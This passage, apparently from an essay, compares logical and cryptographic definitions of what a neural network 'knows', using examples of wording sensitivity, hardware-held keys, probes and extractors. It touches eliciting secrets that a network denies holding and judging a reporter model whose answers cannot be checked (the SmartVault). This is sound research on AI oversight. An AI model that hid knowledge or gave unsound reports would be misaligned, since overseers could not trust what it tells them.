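Suppose a network answers "Yes" when asked whether 7 divides 77, and "No" when asked whether 77 is a multiple of 7. The definition of algorithmic knowledge applies to formulas, but the network receives sentences. If each wording is treated as a separate formula, the network counts as knowing the first but not the second. Halpern and colleagues allow this because an algorithm's answer may depend on how a formula is written.

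The "No" is still a mistake. In the 1994 framework it means that the network does not know that 77 is a multiple of 7. The network implicitly knows this, so its algorithm is unsound. A reply of "?" would have been acceptable. If we treat both wordings as the same formula, we need a rule for combining the answers. Gekhman and colleagues average over wordings, so a network can know a fact to some degree. Someone who depends on the network for medical advice might reasonably require it to answer every wording correctly.

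An extractor can try many wordings and keep any reply that passes the check. If one wording out of a hundred produces 7, the extractor divides 77 by 7 to get its witness. But in the Volvo example, if seven wordings produce "BMW" and three produce "Volvo", the extractor needs another way to choose, and taking the majority gives the wrong answer.

Examiners of people have the same problem. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) compares standardized tests and technical interviews to interactive proofs, in which a few probing questions test for knowledge that people often cannot put into words. Such tests are valid only if what a candidate can visibly do reliably reflects what the candidate knows. Examiners have long experience of how the two are related in people. They can safely assume that most adults who can factor 77 when the question is worded one way can also do it when the wording changes,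 but this assumption fails for a network that can factor 77 in one wording and not in another.

### A secret that its holder cannot read

Each definition must also specify what counts as part of the agent. *Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel et al., 2023) describes a voter, Alice, whose secret voting key is inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the processor's owner cannot read. The hardware signs a vote with the key only if the vote is for Bob. Alice can therefore sell her vote to Mallory, who can be sure that Alice will not vote for anyone else. Alice may still be able to use the same key for other purposes, such as authorising payments.

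With the hardware's help, Alice can pass an ordinary proof of knowledge. The extractor treats Alice and her hardware as a single machine and has access to both, and together they contain the key. But Alice cannot read the key or use it as she likes. Two people who each hold half of the information needed to reconstruct a key can also pass together, although neither has the key by themselves.

Kelkar and colleagues therefore define a proof of complete knowledge, which the prover can produce only with a particular piece of equipment. The key must reach that equipment over a channel that someone can eavesdrop on. The extractor is then a real eavesdropper, not just a device in a mathematical argument, and it never rewinds the prover.

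One of their schemes uses specialised chips sold for mining cryptocurrency. These chips accept only unencrypted inputs and solve certain puzzles much faster than secure hardware can. The verifier sets a puzzle with a time limit, and solving it in time almost certainly requires feeding the chip two valid replies to different challenges for the same first message. In the square-root protocol, this would be like sending the chip both 5 and 50 for u = 25. Anyone watching the chip's inputs could then compute the secret.

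Even sending the key to the verifier is not a proof of complete knowledge. If the connection is encrypted, two people who each hold part of the key could jointly compute the encrypted message without either seeing the whole key. Kelkar and colleagues concede that their proofs guarantee only that *some* entity can learn the key. If Alice rents a chip in someone else's building, that entity might be the chip's owner.

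Suppose a language model can call a program that signs messages with a key but never shows the model the key. If the agent is the model plus the program, an extractor with access to both can get the key from a suitable proof of knowledge. If the agent is only the model, it knows how to get a message signed but does not know the key. A probe of its activations will not find the key, and its own procedure should return "?" when asked for the key's first digit.

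The same choice arises when a network looks up an answer in a database. We could count the database as part of the network's local state or as a source it consults. Anyone who claims that "the model knows" something should therefore specify whether they mean the network alone or the network with its tools.

### A proof that took a long search

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a proof by one of its internal Claude models that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns linear operators, which transform the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. Every linear operator on a finite-dimensional complex space has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector that it at most rescales, so the line through that vector is an invariant subspace (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?*, 2026). Mathematicians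 had asked for decades whether operators on infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces must also preserve some smaller subspace. The Claude model constructed a bounded operator that preserves no closed subspace except the zero point and the whole space.

A formal proof is a good example of a witness because a program can check it line by line. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself replayed the counterexample's formal proof in three independent proof checkers and confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces. Counterexamples were already known for the wider class of Banach spaces.

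In the sense of K_i, the model knew the result all along, as did every other agent. Extraction leads to a similar conclusion if we apply Bellare and Goldreich's definition literally, because the definition counts each message from the prover as one step, however long the prover takes to compute it. Suppose a network would need a month to find a proof. An extractor can query the network for the proof and receive it in a few steps, so the network counts as knowing the proof before it starts the search.

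The 1994 definition has the same fault if the whole search takes place in one round. If we divide the search among successive states, the network returns "?" until the state in which it finds the proof. Under Pass's limit on the extractor's running time, the network also doesn't count as knowing the proof until it has done most of the computation. Under Soysal's threshold, it would count as knowing the proof only once it could produce it within a few seconds.

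The problem also shows how hard it can be to establish soundness. Go Check Yourself notes that two 2023 preprints, one by Per Enflo and one by Charles Neville, claimed the opposite result. A network trained on them might have output "Yes" when asked whether every such operator has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace, and before December 2026 nobody had the right answer to check that output against. A formal proof can be checked without knowing the answer beforehand, and checking it establishes the answer.

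### The answer written into the extractor

Now that the proof is public, anyone can write a program that prints it without consulting a network. If a network knew a proof whenever some efficient program outputs it, every network would know this one. The printing program existed as a mathematical object long before December 2026, although nobody could have written it down then.

Rogaway (2006), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, examines the same problem for hash functions, which turn messages of any length into short strings of fixed length. A hash function is collision resistant if nobody can find two messages with the same output. If outputs are 160 bits long, there are more messages of at most 160 bits than outputs, so collisions must exist. Some short program therefore prints a collision immediately, so no fixed hash function can be collision resistant in the sense that no efficient program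 finds a collision. Rogaway explains that people instead mean that no efficient program *known to us* finds one.

Cryptographers usually avoid this by defining a large family of hash functions and choosing one at random after fixing the attacking program. A program with one collision written into it will then almost certainly fail. Bellare and Goldreich's extractor must similarly be a single program that works for every prover and every input. Rogaway objects that the designers of the widely used hash function SHA-1 gave no sign of having picked it at random from a family.

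His solution is to change the theorem. The usual theorem states that if an efficient attack on a protocol exists, then an efficient program for finding collisions exists, which is trivially true. Rogaway instead writes out a procedure that converts any attack on the protocol into a collision, so anyone who can break the protocol can use it to find one. In the strongest version, the procedure uses the attack without access to its code, so the attack could come from a sealed device, a huge program or a person's brain.

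The search for a factor has this form. The procedure is written out in full, contains no factors, and can find factors using *any* network that answers the questions about F_k. When we apply it to a particular network and N, we can see that the factor did not come from the procedure. The same approach would work for a probe or a set of prompts, as long as researchers publish the method and fix it before they know the answer.

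For ordinary facts, researchers could also use a family of questions. A linear probe with 4,000 weights of 16 bits each has 64,000 bits in all, so there are at most 2^64,000 such probes. If researchers choose the probe after seeing the answers, it could in principle encode up to 64,000 random yes-or-no answers. They would need 64,100 questions to reduce the chance that some probe fits all the answers by luck to 2^(−100). If they fix the probe first and then draw new questions, 100 questions are enough to reach the same probability. This is why it matters that Gekhman and colleagues tested their probe on facts outside its training data.

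The calculation assumes that nobody can predict the answers without the network. A probe might score well on real questions by picking the answers that sound more plausible, and a language model used as an extractor may already contain the facts. Researchers can check for this by running the same extractor on a network that lacks the information. Cryptographers do not need that check, because they assume that finding a witness without the prover is hard. When finding one is easy, as with the factors of 77, an extractor can find the witness without using the prover, so its success is not evidence that the factors came from the prover.

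Researchers could instead train a family of, say, 100 networks, each with a secret word drawn at random from a list of 1,024, and fix one extraction method in advance. Random guessing would get the first two networks' words right less than once in a million attempts. Cywiński and colleagues built a similar setting, although with far fewer secrets.

Neither family is as broad as the cryptographers' "every prover". In the square-root protocol, algebra guarantees that dividing one reply by the other gives a root, whatever machine produced the replies. No comparable law connects a network's activations with the maker of a bus. A method that succeeds on 100 networks with planted words may fail on a network that learned its secret in another way, so the case for using it there rests on experience with similar networks, not on a proof.

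### The case for each definition

The best argument for algorithmic knowledge is that it applies to many kinds of claims, including claims about the weather in London, the claim that a formula has no solution, and the claim that a conversation is a test. It also concerns the answers that an agent can act on. Halpern and colleagues propose algorithmic programs, in which an agent's actions depend on its local state and on what its knowledge algorithm returns. For example, if an AI agent deletes a file once its own procedure confirms that a backup exists, the file is deleted even if a probe could have found doubts in the agent's activations.

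A cryptographer could object that a network counts as having this knowledge whenever it outputs "Yes", even if that answer is wrong. Soundness rules out wrong answers, but it requires correct answers in every state where the network uses the algorithm, and nobody can test a language model on every prompt. Halpern and colleagues partly address this by requiring soundness only for chosen formulas and data. For example, we might require a network to be right about F_k for every N below a million, and check every case. Outside mathematics, a measured error rate on a stated set of questions is a more realistic goal. Either way, someone other than the network has to supply the correct answers.

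Extraction avoids this weakness when witnesses can be checked. People could accept the Claude model's counterexample without trusting the model or already knowing the answer. A successful extraction is also evidence against a network's denial that it has a secret, since a valid factor of N is valid whatever the network outputs.

Logicians could object that most of what people want to know about a network has no such witness. Extracting a factor also shows that it was available, but a failed attempt shows only that a particular method didn't work. To establish that a network does not know a factor in the cryptographers' sense, we would have to rule out every efficient extractor, which usually requires an unproved assumption about what is hard to compute. With algorithmic knowledge, we can prompt the network and see that it returns "?", but we learn little from this if another prompt would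 have produced the factor.

The SmartVault is difficult for both definitions. If the network's reporter answers "Yes" when asked whether the diamond is still there, that tells people little unless the reporter is sound, and in the cases that matter, they cannot tell whether it is right. A photograph might serve as a witness if the camera were secure, but the thief has tampered with it. Researchers could build many simulated vaults in which they know where the diamond is, settle on a method for reading the network, and test it on new vaults. They would still have to assume that the method works the same way on thefts too complicated for them to simulate or understand.
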